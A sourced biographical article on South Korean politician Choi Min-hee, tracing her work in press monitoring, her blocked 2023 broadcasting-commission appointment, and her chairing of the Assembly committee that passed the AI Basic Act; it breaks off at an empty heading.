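# Choi Min-hee: from press monitoring to the chair of South Korea's Science and ICT Committee

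## Press monitoring and the broadcasting regulator, 1985–2008

Choi Min-hee (최민희, born 1960) is a South Korean politician who worked for about twenty years in the movement to free the country's news organisations from control by government and owners. From June 2024 she chaired the National Assembly committee for science, telecommunications, broadcasting and AI law, and in August 2026 she joined the Supreme Council, the elected leadership of the governing Democratic Party. Lee Hyeon-ji (이현지, 2026) reported in *‘국민주권의 날’ 지나도 민주당 내분 여전…최민희 불참 속 신천지 공방* that Choi was still the Council's senior member on 4 December 2026, although the party's ethics panel had voted a week earlier to suspend her for two years, and that an ally on the Council was contesting the decision.

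Two parties dominate South Korean politics, the liberal Democratic Party and the conservative People Power Party. The Democrats were in opposition from 2022 to 2025 and have governed since. The People Power Party governed when the Democrats did not. It has changed its name several times and appears below as the Grand National Party in the 2000s and the Liberty Korea Party in 2020. At the end of November 2026, the People Power Party led the Democrats by 42.6 to 31.8 percent in a poll that Bahk (2026) reported in *DPK support falls to near 5-year low amid infighting*.

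Much of the fighting between these parties in Choi's field has been over who sits on two boards, those of the public broadcaster KBS and of the foundation that owns most of MBC, the other public broadcaster. The broadcasting regulator has a hand in appointing the directors, who in turn choose the broadcasters' executives. This lets the regulator influence public opinion, according to The Korea Times (2024). Both sides have used this power. In 2020, under a Democratic president, the regulator twice rejected the Liberty Korea Party's candidate for the KBS board, a former magazine reporter who had caused an outcry by disparaging the May 18 democratic uprising of 1980. The party called the rejection a political decision made on a pretext, according to Park in *Rejection of KBS Director Nominee with 5·18 Controversial Remarks*. Under a conservative president, a new chair of the regulator took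 office on 31 July 2024 and approved directors for both broadcasters about ten hours later, according to Asia Economy's *Lee Jin-suk, KCC Chairperson, Approves Appointment of Public Broadcaster Directors*.

### An unregistered magazine

When Choi began work as a reporter in 1985, the government told newspapers each day what to print. Lihyun Lin (林麗雲, 2008) describes how the government gained that power in *韓國的報業改革*, a history of press reform in South Korea. Chun Doo-hwan, who took over after the military coup of 1980, revoked the licences of 172 magazines, put most private broadcasters under KBS and cut the number of newspapers from 27 to 21. His government also made publishers and broadcasters dismiss more than 700 journalists. The official grounds were corruption and incompetence, but most of those dismissed belonged to the journalists' association, had campaigned for press freedom or held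 critical views.

The owners of the surviving papers benefited from the closures, which their association publicly endorsed. With fewer competitors, they could fix prices and share out the advertising. Three Seoul dailies, the Chosun Ilbo, the Dong-A Ilbo and the JoongAng Ilbo, grew into national groups in these years. So the reformers came to distrust publishers as well as governments. They also had an older grievance from 1974, when journalists at the Dong-A Ilbo protested against official interference and the government responded by threatening the paper's advertisers with tax audits. Readers sent in more money than the paper had lost, but its management gave way after three months, dismissed 35 journalists and threw out 160 staff who had joined the protest.

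Journalists who had lost their jobs founded the Council for Democratic Press Movement in December 1984. Choi got her start at its magazine, Mal (the Korean word for speech), which was published without official registration. In September 1986 Mal revealed that the government had issued more than 600 press instructions in the ten months to August of that year, and that newspapers had followed eight or nine out of every ten. The compliance rate was more damaging than the number of instructions because it showed that editors were carrying out orders that people could already guess existed. Calculating it required comparing the instructions with what newspapers had printed. Lin does not name Choi in connection with the exposure, so there is no basis for crediting her personally.

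A speaker's biography for SDF's *Media Big Bang!*, a conference held in Seoul in May 2007, lists her later posts. She was a manager at the Council, then a member of its central committee, and in 1994 its director of business. From 1998 she directed education and public relations at the Citizens' Coalition for Democratic Media, then planning and management, before becoming its secretary general. The biography also lists her as co-representative, one of the group's joint heads, in 2004 and 2006.

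The Council later became the Coalition. In *한국 시민언론운동의 특성과 전망*, a study of the citizens' media movement, Jeong Yeon-woo (정연우, 2017) dates the organisation's turning point to 1990, when the Council opened a school for the public and began to admit ordinary citizens as members. It had been a group of dismissed journalists, and the change allowed it to involve readers and viewers in its work.

### How the monitoring works

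Press monitoring grew out of a boycott of the KBS licence fee, which church groups urged households to stop paying because broadcasters had covered the 1985 parliamentary election so one-sidedly. The groups that came out of that campaign began to teach people to watch the news critically and to keep a record of what they saw. Most early complaints were one-off protests against a particular bad report. In Jeong's account, the Coalition made monitoring routine in the 1990s by watching newspapers and television continuously, whether or not there was a scandal.

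Monitoring starts with training. The Coalition's school taught media law and ownership as well as how to read the news, on the view that these usually help explain why a report is slanted. Members then follow a fixed set of outlets, typically the main dailies and the news programmes of the three big networks. Monitors of this kind usually note whether an outlet ran a story, where it appeared, how much room it got, whom the reporter quoted and what the headline claimed. Because one outlet's record proves little by itself, they compare several outlets' coverage of the same subject to see what each left out.

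Jeong describes how the Coalition used the results, though the detail dates from 2008 onwards, after Choi's years there. At first it briefed the public every day on the main newspapers and the three networks. The briefings took a lot of work and drew little attention, and once other outlets offered a morning round-up of the papers, the Coalition turned to reports on single subjects. It produced longer reports on large controversies and had a separate team for elections. It also issued statements and commentaries (177 in 2009, the busiest year), held press conferences and public debates, and petitioned for legislation.

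The Coalition cannot bring out crowds as a trade union can, so besides addressing editors it tries to influence public opinion and, through it, the people who write media law. Jeong points out that this puts it in an awkward position, because a civic group normally reaches the public through the press, and the press has little reason to publicise criticism of itself. The monitoring also involves fewer ordinary members than the word "citizens" suggests. It takes time and some skill, so only the most active members do it, and salaried staff and sympathetic academics do much of the rest.

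### The campaign over "bicycle newspapers"

By the late 1990s the government had largely stopped giving orders to the press, but the monitors still found the same conservative slant, which they attributed to ownership. The three big dailies held 67 percent of the newspaper market in 1997 and 70 percent in 2003. According to the reformers, they held it partly by giving away copies and presents that smaller papers could not afford. In August 1998 the Coalition joined unions and other civic groups in the People's Coalition for Press Reform, an alliance of 48 organisations that sought to change the law.

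The alliance argued that press freedom belongs to the public, which needs to hear a range of views, and not just to publishers who need protection from the state. On this view, a dominant company can threaten press freedom as much as a censor can, so the state can break up a concentrated market in the name of free speech. The alliance proposed this in a draft law in 2000. In a poll it ran with the journalists' association that December, 87 percent of the public and 88 percent of journalists wanted the government to act, though the alliance was itself campaigning for this.

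In 2001 President Kim Dae-jung's government conducted tax audits of 23 media companies in Seoul. The auditors demanded about 506 billion won in unpaid tax, and in August the publisher of the Chosun Ilbo and the president of the Dong-A Ilbo went to jail. The fair-trade regulator limited free copies to a tenth of a paper's subscribed copies and the value of a gift to a tenth of a month's subscription. The big papers promised to comply. In 2003 the alliance returned to the streets, complaining that the papers were still luring subscribers with gifts such as bicycles and mocking them as "bicycle newspapers". This was a well-chosen campaign issue because a bicycle obviously cost more than the limit, whereas editorial bias was harder to prove.

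The Assembly passed a new press law in January 2005. Choi had been co-representative of the Coalition during the year the parties bargained over it. The alliance got much of what it had asked for, but not what it wanted on ownership.

| Subject | The alliance's draft, 2000 | The law, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| When a paper counts as dominant | One paper above 20% of the market, or three above 60% | One paper at 30% or more, or three at 60% or more |
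| Shares held by big business | Below 30%, counting relatives and subsidiaries | Up to half, as before |
| Business data | Full publication of circulation and accounts | Yearly report on circulation, income and finances |
| Editors' independence, readers' committees | Required | Encouraged, and weighed when papers apply for subsidy |
| Public money | Subsidies and a shared delivery system | Both, but no subsidy for dominant papers |

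The Chosun Ilbo and the Dong-A Ilbo challenged the law in the Constitutional Court, which ruled on 29 June 2006. The judges accepted the alliance's principle that the state may limit a publisher's freedom to protect a diversity of views, so they upheld the reporting duties and the subsidy fund. They struck down the special definition of dominance and the rule that kept dominant papers from the fund. Their reasoning hurt the reformers more than the loss of the two clauses. The judges held that large papers were large mainly because readers liked them, which contradicted the belief behind the whole bicycle campaign.

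### Whose side the monitors were on

The conservative press saw all this as politically motivated. In Lin's account, it objected more to the law and the money than to the monitoring reports. The big papers called the 2001 measures a way to suppress the press, and the Chosun Ilbo later wrote that President Roh Moo-hyun, Kim's successor, had used every means, including the press law, to crush critical newspapers. In July 2006 it complained that the new fund was favouring the government's friends. Twelve of 32 applicants had received support, including the left-leaning Hankyoreh and the news site OhmyNews.

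There were grounds for such a charge. Roh had his own dispute with the same newspapers. *Attacks on the Press in 2003*, a Committee to Protect Journalists survey available on Refworld, records that he sued four of the largest for defamation in August of that year. The Coalition had also gone well beyond monitoring. In 1998, after the Chosun Ilbo and its monthly magazine accused a well-known professor of pro-North Korean views, civic groups refused to write for the paper, give it interviews, advertise in it or subscribe to it. The Coalition took a very active part in this boycott. A group that boycotts a newspaper will have trouble persuading that newspaper's readers that it grades the coverage fairly. Choi's own list of publications, in the conference biography, includes a book called *President Roh, Common sense or Hope*.

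The Citizens' Coalition for Democratic Media responded by citing its history. In its *Open letter to Gavin O'Reilly*, addressed to the acting president of the World Association of Newspapers after the law passed, it said it was formed under a military dictatorship to win press freedom and had monitored distorted reports and illegal acts in the media market since 1990. Elsewhere, it said the Chosun Ilbo had sided with whoever ruled, from the Japanese colonial government to the generals and then the conglomerates.

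This answer deals fairly well with the accusation of serving the government. Roh's administration was a reluctant partner. According to the press yearbook that Lin cites, it was passive on reform and shared the conservatives' worry that a tighter cap on big-business ownership would be unconstitutional, which helped defeat the clause the alliance wanted. The answer does much less to address the other half of the charge, that the monitors had chosen their opponents before they read the paper. Lin's own sources lean towards the reformers, several of whom gave interviews, including a former secretary general of the Coalition.

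### Into the regulator

Under Kim and Roh, the movement grew closer to the state. Civic groups sat with officials and broadcasters on the committee that shaped a new broadcasting law, and some activists later took posts in the regulators. Jeong records that other critics asked how much of the reform programme these activists had carried into office, and thinks the movement should watch its former colleagues critically.

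Choi was one of the campaigners who became regulators. By the end of May 2007 she was vice-chair of the Korean Broadcasting Commission, then the broadcasting regulator. The conference biography gives her title but not when she took it up or who nominated her. After years of criticising broadcasters from outside, she now helped to run the body that chose the board directors of KBS and MBC, a power its successor would inherit.

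The conservative Lee Myung-bak won the presidency in December 2007, and his transition team announced that it would scrap the press law. In 2008 the Korea Communications Commission (KCC) replaced the Korean Broadcasting Commission and took on telecommunications as well as broadcasting. The president and the parties in the National Assembly put forward its five members. The Coalition, which had grown used to being heard in government, protested in the streets that summer against what it called the new administration's seizure of KBS.

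## First Assembly term, election conviction and blocked appointment, 2012–2023

Choi entered the National Assembly in 2012 on a proportional seat. Voters cast one ballot for a district candidate and another for a party, and the party vote determines how many candidates from each party's ranked list win seats. Choi's party, then called the Democratic United Party, won 36.45 percent of the party vote, about 7.8 million ballots. Her term ended in 2016, and she did not return to the Assembly until 2024.

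Jin Sung-jun, a fellow Democrat, later said that she had spent the term on the science and broadcasting committee, which she later chaired. His interview in The Asia Business Daily's *Jinseongjun* suggests that she used the seat to keep calling out news reports she thought wrong or slanted against the opposition. She had done much the same at the Citizens' Coalition for Democratic Media, but she was now checking coverage of her own party. Jin meant this as praise, but her opponents made much the same point against her in 2023.

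A committee member had more means of oversight than a press monitor. Under the *Act on the Establishment and Operation of Korea Communications Commission*, as translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, the commission's chair must report to the Assembly or answer its questions on request. The commission also sends the Assembly an annual report on its work, and the Assembly can impeach the chair for breaking the law.

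### Two defeats and a fine

Assembly members elected from a party list usually have to run in a district if they want a second term. In 2016 Choi ran in Namyangju C, a district in a city north-east of Seoul, and came second with 39,425 votes (38.42 percent).

The campaign also left her with a conviction for spreading false information. In April 2018 an appeal court set or confirmed her fine at 1.5 million won, then about $1,400. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Shin Junghoon Fined 900,000 Won for Election Law Violation...Keeps Parliamentary Seat*, a final fine of 1 million won or more for an election crime annuls the offender's election and bars them from standing for five years. Choi had lost, so the ban was the main penalty.

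Judges consider this threshold when they set a fine. The court found that Shin had asked party members to give false answers in an opinion poll so that they could vote twice. It fined him 900,000 won, saying it did not want to undo the voters' choice. In Choi's case, the appeal court thought she should lose the right to stand for election.

Choi ran for mayor of Namyangju in June 2022, although a five-year ban from 2018 would have lasted into 2023. She must therefore have regained her rights early, which normally takes a presidential pardon. She came second again, but by a smaller margin, with 137,915 votes (46.55 percent).

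### How the five seats divide

The KCC has five members, who serve for three years. The president appoints all five but chooses only two, including the chair, and the Assembly recommends the other three. Under Article 5 of the act, the president's party recommends one of those three and the other large parties recommend two. A later copy of the act on CYRILLA, an online collection of laws on digital rights, includes amendments to June 2020 and has the same wording on the seats.

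The president chooses two members and his party chooses one, which gives the government side three votes to two. But members' terms do not end when the government changes, so Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative who took office in May 2022, inherited a five-member commission from his Democratic predecessor, Moon Jae-in. Moon had appointed Ahn Hyung-hwan, a former lawmaker, in March 2020 on the Assembly's recommendation, according to Ryu's *Kim Chang-ryong Professor and Former Lawmaker Ahn Hyung-hwan Appointed as Standing Members*. Two more former lawmakers joined that August, as Son reported in *President Moon Appoints Former Lawmakers Kim Hyun and Kim Hyojae*.

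| Member in March 2023 | Who chose or recommended them | End of term in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Han Sang-hyuk, chair | President Moon | July |
| Kim Chang-ryong | President Moon | 5 April |
| Kim Hyun | Democrats, then in government | August |
| Kim Hyo-jae | Conservatives, then in opposition | August |
| Ahn Hyung-hwan, vice-chair | Conservatives, then in opposition | 30 March |

Three of the five had come from the Democratic side, which was the normal balance under Moon but gave the opposition a majority under Yoon.

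The commission was also under investigation. The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition Parties "That Was Then* lists audits, three raids, the arrest of department heads and a request for a warrant to detain Han, all since September 2022. Much of this stemmed from an allegation that the commission had intervened to lower the judges' scores when the channel TV Chosun renewed its licence in 2020. TV Chosun belongs to the newspaper group that Choi's old organisation had boycotted. People in the industry expected Yoon to put off appointments until he knew what would happen to Han.

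### The vote and the case against her

On 30 March 2023, the day Ahn's term ended, the Assembly voted by secret ballot to recommend Choi for his seat. The Asia Business Daily article *Heo Eun-ah* gives the count as 156 for and 18 against, with one abstention and two invalid ballots. The People Power Party had walked out before the vote, so the 18 votes against her came from opposition lawmakers. Heo, a People Power Party lawmaker, wrote that day that the Democrats were turning the commission into a vanguard for Lee Jae-myung, who then led their party and is now president.

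Her colleague Hong Seok-jun gave examples of Choi's bias in a radio interview on 10 April, which The Asia Business Daily reported in *Hong Seok-jun "Choi Min-hee's Political Bias Goes Too Far... Should Retract*. Choi had called Lee "a successful Jeon Tae-il", after the garment worker who burned himself to death in 1970 to protest against working conditions. She had also attacked the small Justice Party when it criticised Park Won-soon, the late mayor of Seoul, over a sexual harassment case. During the presidential campaign, Hong said, Choi had raised suspicions of sexual harassment over a photograph of Yoon with his arm round a restaurant owner. This put Yoon in an awkward position, because he was the person who had to appoint her.

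Jin replied that he did not know what bias they meant. He considered Choi an expert who had been acting chair of the last Korean Broadcasting Commission and had helped launch the KCC.

The act has no test of a candidate's past opinions. It requires the president to consider expertise, and the 2015 text disqualifies current party members and anyone who resigned from elected office less than three years before. Choi had left the Assembly seven years earlier. She would have had to give up her party membership and stay out of politics while in office, but the same rule had applied to Ahn, Kim Hyun and Kim Hyo-jae. All three of the Assembly's seats had gone to former politicians, which weakened the case for demanding political detachment from her. Hong could still reasonably argue, as a matter of judgement rather than law, that she was more partisan than most.

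He also treated her conviction as a question of fitness. He said a commissioner's most important job was to stop fake news, so a fine for spreading false information was a very serious flaw. Jin pointed out that a court had convicted Ahn of the same kind of offence, and that the People Power Party's predecessor had put Ahn forward. This was an effective answer to the party, but it didn't show that either Choi or Ahn belonged on the commission. In the paper's account, the two men did not discuss what Choi or Ahn had said.

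### Whose seat it was

The more technical objection was that the Democrats had no right to this seat, because conservatives had recommended Ahn and so should choose his successor. The People Power Party's media committee added on 9 April that Choi's appointment would leave one government-side member against four from the opposition, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling Party*. The Democrats replied that Ahn had held an opposition seat and that they were now the opposition.

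Each side could cite a precedent. After the Democrats won the presidency in 2017, they replaced their own earlier nominee, Kim Jae-hong, with Heo Wook. In 2020 the conservatives, by then in opposition, likewise replaced their nominee Kim Seok-jin with Ahn. In both cases the party kept the seat. Jin cited a different case from 2017, in which the seat stayed with the opposition. Pyo Cheol-soo, recommended by the smaller People's Party, succeeded Ko Sam-seok, whom the Democrats had nominated while in opposition.

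Each time, the appointments produced the split that Article 5 requires among the Assembly's three seats, with one member from the president's party and two from the others. The parties' arguments were less consistent. The Asia Business Daily concluded, fairly, that the parties had no consistent rule and argued whatever suited them.

| The Assembly's three seats | From the president's party | From other parties |
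|---|---|---|
| After the 2017 appointments | Heo Wook | Pyo Cheol-soo, Kim Seok-jin |
| After the 2020 appointments | Kim Hyun | Kim Hyo-jae, Ahn Hyung-hwan |
| 2023, with Choi | Kim Hyo-jae | Kim Hyun, Choi |
| 2023, with a People Power Party successor | Kim Hyo-jae and the successor | Kim Hyun |

By this count, the change of government had made Kim Hyo-jae the government party's one member and left the second opposition seat to fill. Recommending Choi therefore complied with the act, while recommending a conservative would not have.

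The People Power Party got its figure of four to one by counting the president's two seats, which Moon had filled. The act sets no ratio for the commission as a whole. The split becomes three to two once a president has filled his own two seats, and Yoon was about to fill his first. Kim Chang-ryong's term ended six days after Ahn's, and Yoon gave that seat to Lee Sang-in, a lawyer. The party's better argument was that whoever wrote the split presumably wanted the government of the day to have the majority. With Choi on the commission, the government would have had to wait for that until July, when Han's term ended.

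The two parties were really fighting over those months. Choi's appointment would have given the Democratic side a three-to-two majority until Han left. Without her, and with Lee Sang-in in place, each side had two votes. The act requires a majority of serving members for any decision, so neither side could pass anything alone. Even a few months' majority could be worth having because the commission had a say over the boards of KBS and MBC.

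### Whether Yoon had to appoint her

The Democrats said Yoon was breaking the law by waiting. On 10 April their floor leader, Park Hong-geun, accused him of trying to neutralise the Assembly's right to recommend, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon's 'Refusal to Appoint Choi Min-hee as Broadcasting Commissioner' Sparks Clash*. Jin cited Article 7 of the act, which requires a new appointment "without delay" when there is a vacancy.

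Article 7 is a weaker basis for this than Jin suggested. The same sentence gives the new member only the rest of the predecessor's term, so it seems to be about members who leave early. Ahn had served his full three years, so there was no remainder to fill. But if the duty does not cover expired terms, the act sets no deadline for replacing members whose terms have ended, and a president could keep the Assembly's seats empty indefinitely. It is hard to believe that anyone designing a five-member commission intended that.

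Another question was whether a recommendation binds the president. Jin thought it did, provided the Assembly had followed the proper procedure. Under the act, the president appoints members "in consideration of their expertise", which suggests he has some discretion, but there is no procedure for rejecting a candidate. Hong defended a refusal by citing Moon, who he said had rejected several conservative nominees to a truth commission and other bodies.

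Politicians and newspapers called a possible refusal to appoint Choi a "veto", although the constitutional veto applies to bills. Yoon had just vetoed a bill on the grain market, and The Asia Business Daily's *In the Midst of 'Political Absence,' Yoon Exercises Veto Power* warned that rejecting Choi as well would make him look like a president who blocked whatever the opposition proposed. Leaving the appointment undone had the same effect on the commission as rejecting her, and drew less attention to Yoon.

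His office was careful not to refuse. On 9 April an official declined to comment on personnel matters but said that Choi should go through vetting first, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office Responds to 'Choi Minhee Withdrawal' Demand*. The official added that the office would consider withdrawing her name if the Assembly formally raised it. The offer meant little, because the opposition controlled the Assembly and had only just voted for her.

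### The legal review

Choi's time as full-time vice-president of the Korea Information Industry Association might have disqualified her, because Article 10 of the act excludes anyone who has worked in a broadcasting or communications business in the past three years. Hong raised this objection in his interview, eleven days after the vote. On 11 April the office of another People Power Party lawmaker, Yoon Doo-hyun, asked the KCC for material on the issue. Two days later the KCC's secretariat referred the question to the Ministry of Government Legislation, which gives official interpretations of statutes.

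The wording of the act slightly favours Choi. Article 5 counts long service at an "organization or institution" in the field as a qualification for the job, while Article 10 uses the word "business". An industry association fits the first term better than the second. But its members may well be companies that the KCC regulates, and the three-year rule is presumably meant to exclude people with such ties. The act also leaves the exact scope of the exclusion to a presidential decree, so its text alone does not settle the matter.

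By 4 May the ministry had not answered. In a statement that day, which The Asia Business Daily reported in *Kim Hyun, Broadcasting and Communications Commission Member, Says "Legislative Office Should Provide*, Kim Hyun rejected the idea that such an opinion normally takes two or three months. She said the ministry had replied to the commission in six days under President Park Geun-hye. Thirty-five days had passed since the vote, whereas Yoon had appointed his own choice, Lee Sang-in, soon after Kim Chang-ryong's term ended. The review had started with a question from Yoon's own party, and while it stayed open he had a respectable reason to wait.

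### A commission of two

Choi withdrew late in 2023, still without an appointment. By then the commission had shrunk to two members, Lee Sang-in and a new chair, Lee Dong-kwan, both chosen by the president. The Assembly's three seats were all empty. One was vacant directly because of the dispute over Choi, and the other two had belonged to Kim Hyun and Kim Hyo-jae, whose terms ended in August.

Two members could still make decisions because the act requires a majority of the members in office, not of all five seats. In practice, the president's nominees could now decide alone on matters they were supposed to decide with three Assembly nominees. This put Yoon in a better position than the two-against-two split in the spring, and a far better one than if Choi had joined the commission.

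The Assembly could still impeach, and the Democrats introduced a motion against Lee Dong-kwan, accusing him of unfair personnel decisions and of making appointments to increase the government's influence over broadcasters. They had 168 of the 298 seats, enough to pass it. On 1 December, hours before the vote, Yoon accepted Lee's resignation, according to The Korea Times (2023). That left Lee Sang-in as the only commissioner, and The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Dong-gwan Chooses Resignation Over Impeachment... Broadcasting Commission Operations Inevitably Paralyzed (Comprehensive)* reported that it was uncertain whether the commission could approve anything important.

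On 6 December, Yoon nominated Kim Hong-il, a former prosecutor who headed the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, as the next chair. Son (2023) reported in *President Yoon nominates former boss to head broadcasting watchdog* that licence decisions for 34 broadcasters were pending. In July 2024, Kim too resigned before the Assembly could vote on impeaching him. The commission still had only two members at the time, Kyunghyang Shinmun reported.

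## Return to parliament and the committee chair, 2024–2026

Choi returned to the National Assembly in April 2024, winning the district of Namyangju A in Gyeonggi Province with 58,135 votes (51.08 percent). It was her first district win, after two losses in the same city. The opposition parties, led by the Democrats, again held a large majority, so they could decide who ran the Assembly's committees.

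On 10 June the Democrats elected 11 committee chairs without the People Power Party. Choi became chair of the Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee, which oversees the science ministry, the KCC and the nuclear safety regulator. She held its first meeting the next day, and no People Power Party member attended, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Ministry of Science and ICT Faces Growing Concerns*.

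### How a chair gets the job

The parties first negotiate how many chairs each will have and which committees they will run. Each party then nominates members for its share, and the full Assembly votes. The vote is easy once the parties have a deal: Kim Jungjae of the People Power Party became chair of the gender equality committee in 2026 with 211 of 247 votes, as The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Jungjae Elected as National Assembly Gender Equality Chair* reported. Without a deal, a majority party can elect its own nominees and leave the other chairs for later. The Democrats did this in 2024 and again in 2026, when they took 11 of the 18 chairs and said they had divided them by share of seats, according to Choi Ki-chul's (최기철, 2026) *법사위원장 서영교…與, 상임위원장 11곳 선출 강행*.

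Parties choose committee chairs more by custom than by law. In Financial News' *Is This Political Retaliation?* (2026), Lee Eon-ju, a Democrat passed over for this committee's chair in 2026, said the party gave chairs to members in at least their third term, one turn each, with some weight for expertise and some preference for women. In 2024 Choi was only starting her second term. Her claim to expertise was strong in broadcasting, where she had been a regulator, and much weaker in science. But Lee also complained that members in their second or third term had become chairs ahead of her, so the party evidently doesn't apply the seniority rule strictly.

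### What she could and could not decide

Under the National Assembly Act, a committee chair sets the agenda and meeting times after consulting the secretaries, the members who negotiate for each side. The chair also runs the debate, which includes giving members the floor and calling breaks. The full committee votes on bills, on summoning witnesses and on filing criminal complaints against people who fail to appear.

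Choi used most of these powers on 25 June 2024, at the first full meeting that both sides attended. The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Hun-ki Demands Resignation of Kim Jang-gyeom* reports that Lee, a Democrat, wanted her to press for the removal of Kim, a People Power Party member who was suing over his dismissal as president of MBC. She said she would consider it and passed the question to the secretaries. Kim said that if the Democrats called Lee Jae-myung their "father", Choi seemed to be playing the "mother", meaning that she was running the meeting for her own party. His colleagues demanded a recess, and she refused.

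KBS president Park Min had stayed away that day, writing that appearing could seriously infringe the independence of public broadcasting and the freedom of the press. Choi rejected this as an excuse and ordered him to come by 3:30 p.m. At about 4 p.m. she tried to get the committee to file a complaint against him. Park was making roughly the same argument that Choi's old movement had made against the generals, that politicians should not interfere in the news. It is a poor reason for the head of a public body to avoid the Assembly's questions, but the Democrats were then trying to change who appointed his board.

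Two votes under Choi's successor show the limits of a chair's authority. Both concerned Lee Jin-sook, a former head of the KCC who had since joined the committee as a People Power Party lawmaker. In October 2026 the Democrats wanted to exclude her from the annual audit of the broadcasting regulator. Seo Hyo-bin (서효빈, 2026) reports in *과방위, 이진숙 제척안 가결* that this required a committee vote, which they won 12 to 0 while her party abstained in protest, and that the law let her appeal to the full Assembly. Seo also reports that a month earlier, even adding an item about her to the day's agenda had required a show of hands, which went 12 to 5.

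These limits constrained Choi only loosely. The Democrats and their allies had most of the seats, so if she could not order something herself, she could usually get it through a vote. The People Power Party often walked out but could not stop her.

### Broadcasting before science

The committee passed four broadcasting bills on 18 June, a week after it first met and before the People Power Party had attended a full session. Three would have enlarged the boards of KBS, the foundation behind MBC and the educational broadcaster EBS, and let academic societies, viewers' committees and broadcasting staff nominate directors. The fourth would have stopped the KCC from making decisions with only two members. Yoon vetoed all four in August.

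The committee also had to examine Yoon's new nominee for the KCC, Lee Jin-sook, a former MBC war correspondent. Her confirmation hearing lasted three days in late July. The opposition accused her of suppressing the union at MBC and of misusing a company credit card when she ran the broadcaster's Daejeon station. According to The Korea Times, the president can appoint a nominee even if the Assembly does not adopt a report by his deadline, and Yoon appointed Lee the day after the deadline passed. The same day, the KCC chose six directors for the MBC foundation and recommended seven for KBS.

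Opposition members of the committee went to the police about the credit card. Choi's old organisation, the Citizens' Coalition for Democratic Media, joined a press conference where Kim Hyun, the former KCC commissioner and now a Democratic lawmaker, called on Lee to resign. The People Power Party said the president had the right to make the appointment. The Assembly impeached Lee in early August, which suspended her. She returned to work in January 2025 after the Constitutional Court split four to four.

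Science ministry officials had expected something like this. In June 2024 a senior official told The Asia Business Daily that a long deadlock could make science bills a low priority again. The last Assembly had let several of the ministry's bills lapse, including the AI Basic Act and the repeal of a law restricting mobile phone subsidies, although the parties largely agreed on both. Lawmakers with an interest in science also avoided the committee. The minister had asked a gathering of newly elected members to support science bills, but only three of those present chose to join the committee.

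On 12 August Choi Su-jin, a People Power Party lawmaker, proposed splitting the committee into one for science and telecommunications and one for the media. She said in The Asia Business Daily's *Remove 'Broadcasting' from the Science and ICT Committee* that the subcommittee for science bills had not met since the new Assembly opened, and she blamed the Democrats' fight over broadcasting. Her own party's boycott of the committee in its first two weeks probably contributed, but it explains only a small part of the two-month gap, and the committee passed four broadcasting bills during the boycott.

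Broadcasting disputes were distracting the committee from ICT before Choi became chair. In June 2021, a year into the previous Assembly, it had 314 items pending and was arguing over an audit of TBS, a Seoul broadcaster, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Branded as the 'Perennial Last Place'... ICT Issues Lost*. Any chair of a committee that handles both subjects would have faced pressure to focus on broadcasting, and Choi, who had worked on little else since 1985, was unlikely to resist it.

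The Democrats presented their priorities as resistance to a takeover. On 31 July their floor leader, Park Chan-dae, accused Yoon of trying to seize the public broadcasters. The timing partly supports their argument, because new directors would serve for three years, whereas the AI bill could wait until autumn without obvious harm. What the rush achieved is less clear, since neither the bills nor the hearing prevented the appointments.

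### The AI Basic Act in committee

A lawmaker first introduced a general AI bill in July 2020, according to the OECD, which keeps a database of national AI policies. A version from December 2022 came close to a deal in May 2024 but expired when the old Assembly's term ended. Members of the new Assembly submitted 19 such bills.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Public hearing on the AI bills | The committee |
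| 13 November | Agreement to pass an AI law | The two main parties' policy chiefs |
| 21 November | Approval of the text, with a new power for the ministry to investigate | The bill subcommittee |
| 26 November | Unanimous approval of one bill merging the 19 | The committee |
| 17 December | Approval | The Legislation and Judiciary Committee |
| 26 December | Passage | The full Assembly |

The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill, 'Green Light'* reported the policy chiefs' deal of 13 November, and the subcommittee finished only eight days later. Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and Yoo's *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval* (2024) both describe the committee's vote on 26 November as unanimous.

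Choi's part in this was mainly procedural. As chair, she was responsible for scheduling the hearing and bringing the merged bill to a vote. The content came from the 19 bills, the party leaderships removed the political obstacle, and the subcommittee settled the wording. Assembly records can make her role look larger, because a committee that merges several bills submits the result as its own and the chair counts as its formal proposer, but this isn't evidence that she wrote it. The bill also didn't need her vote, since nobody opposed it.

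She had more influence over the pace. The Asia Business Daily's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed* reported that the subcommittee added the ministry's power to investigate companies and approved it within a single day. The subcommittee also left out penalties for "prohibited AI", meaning uses the law would have banned outright. Critics asked whether members had discussed either point enough. Some lawmakers' offices replied that constant hearings and plenary sessions had overloaded them. On the day of the committee's vote, Yoo noted that the details of the bill were still not public. Choi did not control the plenary calendar, but she and her majority decided how many hearings the committee held. Starting on the AI bills earlier would have left more time for the text.

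The Judiciary Committee approved the bill although members still disagreed about whom it should cover and about copyright in the data used for AI. The science ministry said later legislation could deal with this, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. By then Yoon had declared martial law, on 3 December, and the Assembly had impeached him. The bill still passed with overwhelming support from both sides, law professor Kyoungjin Choi writes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

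The AI Basic Act combines support for the industry with fairly light duties. The science ministry must draw up a plan every three years, and a National AI Committee under the president deliberates on policy, investment and regulation, according to Foley's *South Korea National Assembly Passes New AI Bill*. The state helps pay for research, data infrastructure and small companies, and the act provides a legal basis for an AI safety institute. Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, which The Asia Business Daily's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'* describes as systems that can significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights. Companies that offer high-impact or generative AI must meet transparency and safety requirements. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents and investigate.

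### A ministry for AI

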